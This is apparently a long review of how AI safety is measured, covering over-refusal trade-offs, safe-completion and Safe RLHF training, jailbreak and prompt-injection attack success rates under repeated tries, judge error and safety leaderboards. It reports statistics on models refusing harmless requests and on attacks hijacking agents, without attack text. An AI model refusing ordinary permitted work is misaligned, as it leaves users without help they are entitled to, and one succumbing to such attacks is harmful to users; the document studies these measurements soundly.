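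Suppose a company is choosing between two models, R and H. These figures are invented.

| | R | H |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts: refuses | 99% | 90% |
| Harmful prompts: answers safely | 0% | 9.5% |
| Harmful prompts: answers harmfully | 1% | 0.5% |
| Harmless prompts: refuses | 30% | 3% |

R leads on refusal rate, by 99% to 90%. H leads on harmful output, with half R's rate.

The over-refusal figures bring in the mix of requests. Suppose the company counts a response as correct if the model refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one. If a fraction $p$ of requests are harmful, the shares of correct responses are

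$$\text{R: } 0.99p + 0.70(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{H: } 0.90p + 0.97(1-p)$$

The two are equal when $p = 0.75$. R does better when more than three quarters of requests are harmful, as in many safety tests, and H does better when fewer are. The table applies these rates to 100,000 requests.

| Share of harmful requests | Correct responses, R and H | Harmful answers, R and H | Harmless requests refused, R and H |
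|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96.1% and 90.7% | 900 and 450 | 3,000 and 300 |
| 50% | 84.5% and 93.5% | 500 and 250 | 15,000 and 1,500 |
| 1% | 70.3% and 96.9% | 10 and 5 | 29,700 and 2,970 |

If the company also counted safe answers to harmful prompts as correct, H's first term would rise from 0.90 to 0.995 and H would score higher at every mix.

So far the example assumes that answers to harmless requests never do harm. In practice, some requests that look harmless come from people with bad intentions. When 1% of requests are harmful, H gives five fewer harmful answers to them than R does, but it also answers 26,730 more of the requests that look harmless. If more than about one in 5,300 of those extra answers did harm, H would do more harm in total. When half of all requests are harmful, the threshold is about one in 54. A company with mostly innocent customers therefore has two reasons to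 consider how the models respond to harmless-looking prompts as well as harmful ones. R would turn away many of those customers, and harm from H's extra answers could cancel its small advantage on harmful prompts.

H's lead also depends on the judge. If one in every 19 of H's answers that the judge rated safe was actually harmful, H's true rate of harmful output would be 1%, the same as R's.

### Judging the output instead of the request

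OpenAI made a change of this kind in training GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. It had trained its earlier models to judge whether a request was acceptable and then comply or refuse. It trained GPT-5 to judge whether its own answer would be safe, an approach Yuan and colleagues call safe completion.

Two prompts illustrate the problem. Both ask for the same technical details about setting off a firework material from a distance, but one reads like an engineering question and the other is worded a little more suspiciously. OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, answered the first in full and refused the second. GPT-5 declined to give the specifications for the engineering version, but it explained why, pointed to fire-safety standards and offered to draft questions for the manufacturer.

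Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the second, it learns by reinforcement. One automated grader gives each response a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, and another gives it a helpfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

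$$r = h \cdot s$$

A detailed answer that clearly breaks the policy has $s = 0$ and gets no reward. A bare refusal has $s = 1$ but gets little reward because its helpfulness score, $h$, is low. That score also counts indirect help, such as a safe alternative, so the model can get a good reward even when it can't do what the user asked.

Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximizing helpfulness within the limits of the policy, but multiplying the safety score $s$ by the helpfulness score $h$ does not strictly enforce those limits. A mildly unsafe response with $s = 0.7$ and $h = 1$ earns 0.7, while a fully compliant response with $s = 1$ and $h = 0.6$ earns 0.6. How strictly training enforces the policy therefore depends on how heavily the safety grader penalizes small violations.

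OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behavior. Under the new policy, the test is whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than whether the user wants instructions. The model can answer a question about car thieves' methods with a broad overview but no usable technique. Intent still matters, but only if the user states a clear wish to do harm, in which case the model should refuse even information that it could otherwise give.

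### How safe completion compared with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of two models trained in the same way except for the safety method. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, took four responses to each, and had an automated grader mark every response as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy. The grader also rated the safe responses for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

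In the controlled comparison, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and dangerous uses, and left it about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious prompts. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. These gains are larger, but they are weaker evidence for the training method because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

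In a separate test, human reviewers compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote each response.

| | Responses judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers' results are the most persuasive part of the paper because they don't rely on the policy that shaped the training. They show a large gain in helpfulness with no loss of safety. The safety gain in the controlled comparison is small, and Yuan and colleagues describe the two models as matched.

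GPT-5 Thinking's failures were also milder than o3's. On 620 prompts about biological risks, an automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A refusal rate does not capture this difference, because a vague hint and a working recipe both count as failures to refuse.

The helpfulness result on malicious prompts deserves less weight. A bare refusal gets the lowest mark, 1, and a response that adds safety education or general guidance gets 2. A model that learned to refuse such prompts therefore scores badly for doing what its developer wanted, and adding advice to each refusal would raise its score by one point. The averages also leave out unsafe responses, so each model's average covers a different set of answers.

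The safe-completion model in the controlled pair was slightly less safe than the other model in one area, malicious prompts about illicit behavior, although the researchers think the extra failures were probably less severe. OpenAI designed the method, wrote the policy and supplied the prompts, so an independent test would be valuable.

The result also depends on how refusal is defined. GPT-5's reply to the firework question declines the request and offers alternatives. Under XSTest's rules, this would be a full refusal if the question were on the harmless list. On Yuan and colleagues' scale, concrete alternatives that advance the user's goal earn 3 out of 4. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model refusing the same requests but steers its refusals towards explanations and constructive suggestions.

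### Refusals traded against wrong answers

A model can also refuse because it doesn't know the answer. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) reports results for hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused as many as 70% of the questions and rarely hallucinated. On questions about real people, OpenAI's o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct responses as the Claude models, but also more wrong ones.

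A table of hallucination rates would put the Claude models ahead of o3, and a table of correct answers would put o3 ahead. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was roughly the same for o3 and the two Claude models. Call this ratio $k$. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points and a refusal scores zero, then each model's score per question is

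$$\text{correct} - \lambda \times \text{wrong} = (k - \lambda) \times \text{wrong}$$

where "correct" and "wrong" are shares of all questions. If $\lambda$ is below $k$, the model that answers more often wins. If $\lambda$ is above $k$, the model that refuses more often wins. The choice between them therefore depends on how much damage a wrong answer does, which is different for a pub quiz and a drug dose.

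Refusing less doesn't always mean more mistakes. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did best on the questions about people, ahead of o3 and the Claude models. The test conditions were also unusual. None of the models could search the web, and they all do extremely well on such questions when they can. OpenAI had chosen the SimpleQA questions to be difficult for ChatGPT, and in the test about people, a single wrong detail made the whole response count as a hallucination. OpenAI warns against drawing sweeping conclusions from these results.

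Later figures suggest that OpenAI's models kept answering when unsure. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that on SimpleQA, the August version of GPT-5 had 46% accuracy and a 49% hallucination rate, and the October version had 44% and 52%. If the remaining responses were refusals, each version declined only about one question in twenty. With $\lambda = 1$, both would score below zero, which is the score a model would get by refusing every question.

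### Average harm in training

Developers also have to choose between limiting average harm and limiting harm in every case. This choice arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to earn a high reward. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a separate cost model for harm. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each one safe or harmful. The cost model learned to score harmful responses above zero and safe ones below zero.

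Dai and colleagues begin with the requirement that they want:

$$C(x, y) \le 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y$$

They consider this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, because a model can give so many different responses, and they replace it with a limit on the average:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(x, y)] + d \le 0$$

Here $d$ is a margin that the developer can raise to make the limit stricter. Safe RLHF says that $d$ is meant to control the probability of harmful responses. But a limit on the average cost controls that probability even less here than in Safety Gym, where a safe step has a cost of zero and can only dilute the cost of an unsafe one. In Safe RLHF, an especially safe response has a negative cost and can cancel out harmful responses. Suppose that nine responses in ten are harmful with a cost of 1, and the tenth is safe with a cost of −10. The average is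 −0.1, which is within the limit when $d = 0$, although 90% of responses are harmful. Markov's inequality, which gives at least a weak guarantee when costs are nonnegative, doesn't apply here.

The method worked much better than this worst case. After three rounds of training, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the researchers' own test prompts. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose. This is good evidence that training made the model safer.

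### Penalizing each unsafe prompt

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the offsetting of harmful responses by very safe ones "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, removes it by setting every negative cost to zero before averaging. A quantity that is never negative can average zero only if it is always zero, so

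$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{C(x, y),\, 0\}\big] \le 0 \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad C(x, y) \le 0 \ \text{ with probability one}$$

This is an exact conversion of the per-response limit that Dai and colleagues gave up on into a limit on an average.

RePO sorts each batch of training responses into safe and unsafe ones, and trains the model to be more helpful on the prompts with safe responses. On prompts with unsafe responses, it balances helpfulness against a penalty for unsafe output. The weight on this penalty rises whenever unsafe responses occur and never falls, though Peng and colleagues cap it to keep training stable. In Safe RLHF, the weight can fall once the average harmfulness of responses is within the limit.

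One experiment started with a model whose average cost was already below zero but whose responses were unsafe nearly half the time. Training with a limit on average cost did not improve safety further, while training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

They then compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which trains directly on people's preferences, first for one goal and then for the other. The average cost and the first safety percentage below come from the cost model. The second safety percentage comes from GPT-4 and mostly covers different prompts.

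| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
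| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

This is a fair test of the definitions because it reports both the average cost that Safe RLHF limits and the share of safe responses that RePO is meant to raise. Safe RLHF keeps average cost well under its limit on both starting models, yet between 9% and 23% of its responses are unsafe. RePO doesn't meet its own standard of no unsafe responses, but it comes closer than the other methods. It also has the lowest average cost, so it ranks first under both definitions.

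On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF is safer than SACPO according to the cost model but less safe according to GPT-4. The prompts also differed, so either the judge or the prompts could explain the reversal. The cost model was used to train RePO, which could inflate the scores it gives RePO, so GPT-4's ratings are better evidence that RePO's advantage is real.

### High confidence about an average

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness of Safe RLHF. A developer estimates average cost from a sample of responses, so a model can appear to meet the limit by luck. Their method, HC-RLHF, aims to satisfy

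$$\mathbb{P}\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x, y)] \le \tau\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold for average cost. The method first trains a model against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its cost. It then tests the model on prompts set aside for the purpose, and releases it only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is low enough. Otherwise it returns no model.

As with PLS, the probability applies to the average cost, not the share of harmful responses. With $\delta = 0.1$, at most one training run in ten should release a model whose true average cost is too high. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble those in training.

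Chittepu and colleagues tested the guarantee by training a small model 30 times with a threshold of 0 and a tolerated failure rate of 10%. None of the 30 models exceeded the threshold. If the runs were independent, this rules out a failure rate above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the 10% tolerated. They don't report the same experiment for Safe RLHF.

The researchers compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF in one trial at each of five thresholds. Both methods passed at 0, the usual threshold for Safe RLHF, and at −4 and −7. Only HC-RLHF passed at −9 and −12. The researchers acknowledge that one trial cannot measure a failure rate, which HC-RLHF is designed to control.

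In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's response for harmlessness 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. This is mildly encouraging, but choosing the better of two responses doesn't test average cost or the reliability of training.

The threshold, an average cost of zero, also has no fixed meaning in these tests. In Safe RLHF, training on safe and harmful labels sets the cost model's zero at the boundary between them. Chittepu and colleagues left out that part of the training, so their cost model learned only from the difference in cost between two responses, and adding 10 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well. Both methods used the same cost model, so this gave neither an advantage.

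*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the average with the whole distribution of costs. For every level of cost $r$, the new model should be no more likely than a reference model to exceed it:

$$\mathbb{P}[C_{\text{new}} > r] \le \mathbb{P}[C_{\text{reference}} > r] \quad \text{for every } r$$

Under this rule, very safe responses can't make up for harmful ones, because the new model must do at least as well as the reference model at the harmful end of the scale. But if the reference model answers harmfully half the time, the new model may too.

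### When a refusal rate is enough

Refusal is easy to recognize. In Röttger and colleagues' study, nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals used the same short apology, so a simple text search could find them. The annotators agreed on 94% to 98% of the refusal and compliance labels for each model. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed only 67% of the time about safety. The crowdworkers had a harder task and were not the study's authors, but such a wide gap suggests that harm is much more difficult to judge. OpenAI found that automated graders tended to make mistakes when a model declined in a nuanced way rather than bluntly.

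It is hard to dispute that a model should refuse the most serious requests. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the evaluator doesn't have to decide how much detail would be too much. Even OpenAI's safe-completion policy requires a refusal in that case.

The case against refusal rates is that they are only as good as the list of prompts. A list of openly suspicious requests would have given o3 credit for refusing the suspicious version of the firework question and missed that it fully answered the neutral version. Refusal rates also don't show how much less useful a more cautious model is to ordinary users. And a developer that replaces refusals with safe completions may seem to have made its models less safe even when human reviewers find them safer.

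A refusal rate is enough to measure safety only for requests where any help is too much, and these are rarer than they may seem. Biological weapons are among the gravest dangers, but Yuan and colleagues say that most high-risk biology questions are dual-use, so an evaluator usually has to read the answers to those too.

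## Attack success rates that count different things

A language model's attack success rate depends on how many tries the testers make and on who decides whether a try has worked. Published studies differ on both. Chouldechova and colleagues examine when two such rates are comparable and conclude that many published comparisons, including some in well-cited papers, don't support the claims researchers base on them.

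### Two conditions for a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues' first condition, conceptual coherence, requires that the two estimands be quantities it makes sense to compare. Two-year and three-year survival rates don't meet it. The second condition, measurement validity, requires each rate to measure its estimand accurately. Two hospitals' three-year survival rates would fail this second condition if one hospital missed more deaths.

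To define what an attack success rate is meant to estimate, an evaluator has to state what counts as a harmful response, which harmful goals the rate covers, and what the attacker can do, including how many tries they get. The evaluator then uses a judge as a proxy for the definition of harm and a list of prompts as a proxy for the goals. A precise definition isn't enough because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, an evaluator could define an unsafe response as one containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly without learning anything about safety.

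### One try or 392

Their main example is a 2023 comparison in which Huang and colleagues tested two attack methods on the same model, reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31, and concluded that the first method was more effective. But the first method was counted as succeeding on a goal if any of 392 responses succeeded, while the second had one response per goal.

If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $K$ tries is

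$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, this is about 0.98, so a method that works once in a hundred tries would score higher than 0.89. Even a method with a 0.1% chance per try would score about 0.32, slightly more than the second method's score.

This doesn't show that the second method is better. It generates 500 candidate attacks for each goal, and Huang and colleagues tested only the last one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the 500, so that both methods get the same number of tries.

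The formula also assumes that every goal is equally hard, which can make a large difference. If a model always complies with 20 of 100 harmful prompts and never with the other 80, the attack success rate is 20% with either one try or 49 tries per prompt. If the model instead has a 20% chance of complying with any prompt on each try, the rate is still 20% with one try but almost 100% with 49.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this when they reran part of the experiment on Meta's Llama 2. They sampled 49 responses to each prompt under each of many settings, some of which make the model's word choice more random. On the larger of two chat models, the one-try rate stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with randomness. More random settings lowered the chance of success on many prompts but raised it slightly above zero on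 others, and a slight chance is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries. On the smaller chat model, the one-try rate rose more noticeably, so the settings themselves had some effect there.

Baselines need the same number of tries as the attacks they are compared with. Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 attack methods, giving each about 50 tries per goal, but sent the unaltered prompts only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unaltered prompts to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, 83% succeeded at least once. Chu and colleagues' best method scored 88% on that model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the judges differed and the setting was far more random than usual.

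A follow-up experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used a more ordinary setting, the default randomness of a popular program for running such models. It sent 50 unaltered requests to the same Llama 2 model. The strictest judge counted no successes with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request it counted a success on half of the requests. One author, who read the responses without written criteria, put the figure at about 42%.

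Nguyen and colleagues also found that two attack methods swapped ranks when given the same limit on responses per goal. On one model, the first method scored 32% with one response per goal, and the second scored 64% with up to 25. When both could use up to five, the first scored 66% and the second 16%. The number of responses may not explain the whole reversal, because the change also cut the second method's starting points from five to one. The researchers ran the experiment once, on 50 requests.

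The best-of-many rate is relevant if attackers can easily retry, while the one-try rate is more relevant if a failed attempt locks them out.

Success rates based on different numbers of tries can still be compared if the system that faced more tries has the lower rate, because extra tries can only raise the rate. For example, Anthropic's 2026 tests measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, while fifteen attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time. Opus 5 therefore did better on this test despite facing more tries. The scores of 0.89 and 0.31 can't be compared this way, because the method with more tries also has the higher score.

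### How judge error separates equal systems

Two rates can estimate the same quantity and still mislead if the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. Let $\alpha$ be a system's true success rate with one try per goal. Let $t$ be the judge's true-positive rate, the share of harmful responses that it flags, and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. The expected score is

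$$\text{score} = t\alpha + f(1 - \alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems whose true attack success rate is 0.5. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet one scores 0.60 and the other 0.46. These figures determine the judge's error rates on each system. Suppose the judge flags a fraction $t$ of the harmful responses and a fraction $f$ of the harmless ones. Since half the responses are harmful, the score is $(t + f)/2$ and the accuracy is $(t + 1 - f)/2$. An accuracy of 0.8 gives $t - f = 0.6$, so $t$ is the score plus 0.3 and $f$ is the score minus 0.3.

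An evaluator who knows $t$ and $f$ can reverse the calculation:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{score} - f}{t - f}$$

| | Score | $t$ | $f$ | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5 |
| System Y | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5 |

The judge is more likely to flag responses from X than from Y, whether or not they are harmful. Its overall accuracy would not show this.

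The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), whose attack succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, respectively.

Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attack methods on three models and found an even larger gap. One method ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when the judge only checked for the absence of refusal phrases. It ranked last, with 2.7%, when a language model rated how specific and convincing each response was. One model merely restated the request in 31 of 50 responses. Part of this gap arises because the first judge measures whether a model refuses, while the second measures whether it gives useful help.

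### What the correction needs

Epidemiologists have long used this correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and derive a margin of error for the corrected score. The evaluator estimates $t$ and $f$ from a sample of human-labelled responses, and uncertainty in those estimates makes the corrected score less certain.

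That uncertainty can be large. Suppose people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses from each of systems X and Y. By Lee and colleagues' formula, each corrected score would have a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points, even with unlimited test prompts. The margin on the difference between the systems would be about 13 points, almost as large as the 14-point false gap that the correction removes.

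To save money, an evaluator might estimate $t$ and $f$ once and use them for every system. With the averages across X and Y ($t = 0.83$ and $f = 0.23$), the corrected scores would be 0.62 and 0.38. The false gap would grow from 14 points to 23, so the correction would make the comparison worse.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) analyses this problem. A shared correction divides any mismatch between systems by $t - f$, so a weak judge magnifies it. In a test on biology exam questions, two judges were both much better at telling right from wrong answers for one model than for another. Applying a shared correction produced a confident but wrong estimate that the more accurate model was less accurate. The same algebra applies to judging harm.

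Some researchers correct only for false alarms, by multiplying the score by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful. This leaves out the harmful responses that the judge missed:

$$\text{score} \times \text{precision} = t\alpha$$

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommends this correction, along with reporting how many harmful responses the judge catches. In its tests on 596 responses with human labels, a purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful ones, while three general language models caught between 6% and 65%. Correcting for precision alone would give a rate close to the true one for the classifier, but only about one-seventeenth of the true rate for the judge that caught 6%.

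### False alarms over many tries

Judge error does more damage when success means the best of many responses. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, the probability that it flags at least one of 392 harmless responses is

$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$$

A model that never produced anything harmful would then have an attack success rate of 98%. The simple correction uses error rates for single responses, so it doesn't work for a score like this.

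For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers collected 6,642 human labels on responses to several attack methods, including one that can draw up to 10,000 responses per goal. In one comparison, that method had the highest success rate before correction for precision and the lowest afterwards. The researchers advise evaluators to collect several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

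They also found that four judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of responses, and that accuracy depended on which model produced the responses. When the prompts were unaltered, one judge was right 45% of the time for a small Llama model and 58% for a larger Gemma model. These results are strong evidence that a judge's flag alone doesn't establish a successful attack. They don't show that the judges are near chance on all output, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that are easiest to judge.

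### Prompts wrongly labelled harmful

Even a perfect judge of compliance would give misleading scores if the prompts were harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts in 16 categories, each meant to elicit something that major AI companies' usage policies prohibit. One prompt is a request for tips on using adult dating apps. In some categories, models complied with at least 80% of the prompts on the first try, without any attack.

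Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one prompt, was borderline for seven, and clearly would not have broken it for two. Many of the prompts ask whether the model can do something, such as generate campaign materials, without giving details of the campaign. Meta's Llama 3 sometimes responded by asking for more information.

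Chu and colleagues reported a success rate of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban on political activities. If two of the ten prompts could not lead to a violation, the true rate could be at most 80% if all seven borderline cases counted, and at most 10% if none did. Other readers of the policy might classify some prompts differently, but the range shows how much the rate depends on how the prompts are classified.

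The same problem affects comparisons between categories. A higher success rate for adult content than for crime may only mean that the adult-content prompts were milder.

### Evaluations that fix the number of tries

Some evaluators now report success rates at several fixed numbers of tries. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested whether hidden instructions could make an AI agent carry out five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one try and 80% with 25. CAISI also developed new attacks for the model it was testing, which raised the success rate on one set of tasks from 11% to 81%. A low attack success rate on old attacks is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do against an attacker who adapts.

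The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every try had the same independent chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten tries and 99% with 100. Testers therefore need to measure success over many tries directly, or estimate how much the chance varies between attackers' goals, as *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) does.

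The gap between two models depends on how many tries attackers get, even when both models face the same number. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, attacks succeeded about 15 times as often on GPT-5.6 Sol as on Opus 5 with one try, and ten times as often with 15 tries.

This kind of reporting is not yet standard. VentureBeat's comparison found that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave attack success rates at up to 200 tries, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, advises evaluators to choose the numbers of tries before testing and report the results for all of them, so that nobody can pick a flattering result afterwards.

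*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a single score that gives less credit to attacks that need more steps. This is better than counting a success on the first try the same as one on the last, but a method that reaches half of its goals immediately could get the same score as one that reaches all of them slowly. Reporting success rates after different numbers of tries would distinguish the two.

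Papers are also reporting judge error in more detail. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defence for models that accept audio, compares its automated judge with human labels on 500 responses. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe responses as unsafe and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones, so it rated 45% of the responses unsafe, compared with 37% for the human labels. *SARSteer* argues that this bias makes the defence look less effective than it is. That follows if the judge's error rates are the same with and without the defence, but readers can't check this from one table that pools all 500 responses. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge errors separately for each system and attack method.

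### Finding faults without comparing rates

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their criticism to rates used for comparison. Much red teaming, or testing by deliberate attack, instead aims to discover whether a system has a particular fault. One confirmed example is enough for that, however many tries it took. In a public competition that CAISI helped analyze, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and found at least one successful attack against every model.

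## Rankings of released models across safety benchmarks

Leaderboards of released models provide observational evidence. Evaluators test the models as they are, and any two may differ in size, training data, release date and safety training all at once.

When many models have been scored on several benchmarks, researchers often calculate correlations between the benchmarks. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the models. It is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models identically, −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. A high correlation means that a model's place on one benchmark predicts its place on the other, but it doesn't explain why. Larger models might be safer because they understand requests better, or because the companies that can afford to train them also spend more on safety. Two benchmarks can also correlate because they share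 a flaw.

### What three leaderboards count as safe

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines five existing tests into a leaderboard run by Stanford University. HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and Anthropic Red Team consist of harmful requests. XSTest is the over-refusal test discussed earlier, and BBQ uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model relies on stereotypes. BBQ's questions have correct answers, and two language models judge the responses to the other four tests.

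*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark from the industry association MLCommons. The benchmark covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm and specialized advice on subjects such as health and law. Each test consists of one prompt and one response.

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, rank 26 models on 57 safety datasets together with tests of capability.

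| Leaderboard | What counts as safe | How it treats refusals | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | A harmless response, or the correct answer on BBQ | Refusing helps on harmful prompts and hurts on XSTest's harmless ones | Average of the five scores |
| AILuminate | A response that doesn't violate the standard for its hazard | Refusing passes, and there is no separate test of over-refusal | One of five grades, from Poor to Excellent |
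| Libra-Leaderboard | Depends on the dataset | Two of the 57 datasets carry the label "over-sensitive", and XSTest is also included | Closeness to a perfect score on both safety and capability |

HELM Safety's judges can also give partial credit. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) explain that a harmless response usually gets only 0.5 out of 1 if it doesn't explicitly refuse. On this scale, model R from the earlier invented comparison would score 0.99 on harmful prompts and model H about 0.95, even though H gives half as many harmful answers.

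### How one test decides an average

HELM Safety weights its five tests equally, but a test on which every model does well has little effect on the ranking. The table uses November 2025 scores from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). The middle column averages the four tests other than HarmBench.

| Model | HarmBench | Other four tests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
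| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

HarmBench accounts for nearly all of Gemini's deficit against GPT-5. Without it, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini would be practically tied. Gemini has the best score of the six models on two tests, Anthropic Red Team and XSTest.

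Over-refusal has little influence on the average. Harmless prompts make up 250 of XSTest's 450, and XSTest is one test of five, so they account for about 11% of the overall score. Imagine a model that refused every open-ended request but scored 0.97 on BBQ. If each refusal earned 1 on a harmful prompt and 0 on a harmless one, its overall score would be

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + \frac{200}{450} + 0.97}{5} \approx 0.88$$

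It would rank above DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4 despite being almost useless.

AIR-Bench takes its risk categories from company policies and government regulations. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.93 to 0.90. Claude is ahead on content safety and societal risks, and the two tie on legal risks. GPT-5's lead comes entirely from the fourth category, system and operational risks, where it scores 0.98 and Claude scores 0.81. Averaged over the other three categories, Claude would lead by 0.93 to 0.91.

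The six models rank in the same order on HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, if unrounded averages separate Gemini from Llama. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the leaderboards differ widely on how much safer GPT-5, in first place, is than Grok 4, in last. The gap between them is 0.14 on HELM Safety and 0.53 on AIR-Bench.

Even within HarmBench, models' ranking depends on whether the prompts include an attack. Kaiyom and colleagues retested nine older models with text added to the prompts to defeat their safeguards. Scores fell by an average of 26%. Claude 3 Haiku dropped from second to fourth and GPT-4 Turbo from third to sixth, while GPT-4o mini rose from fourth to second.

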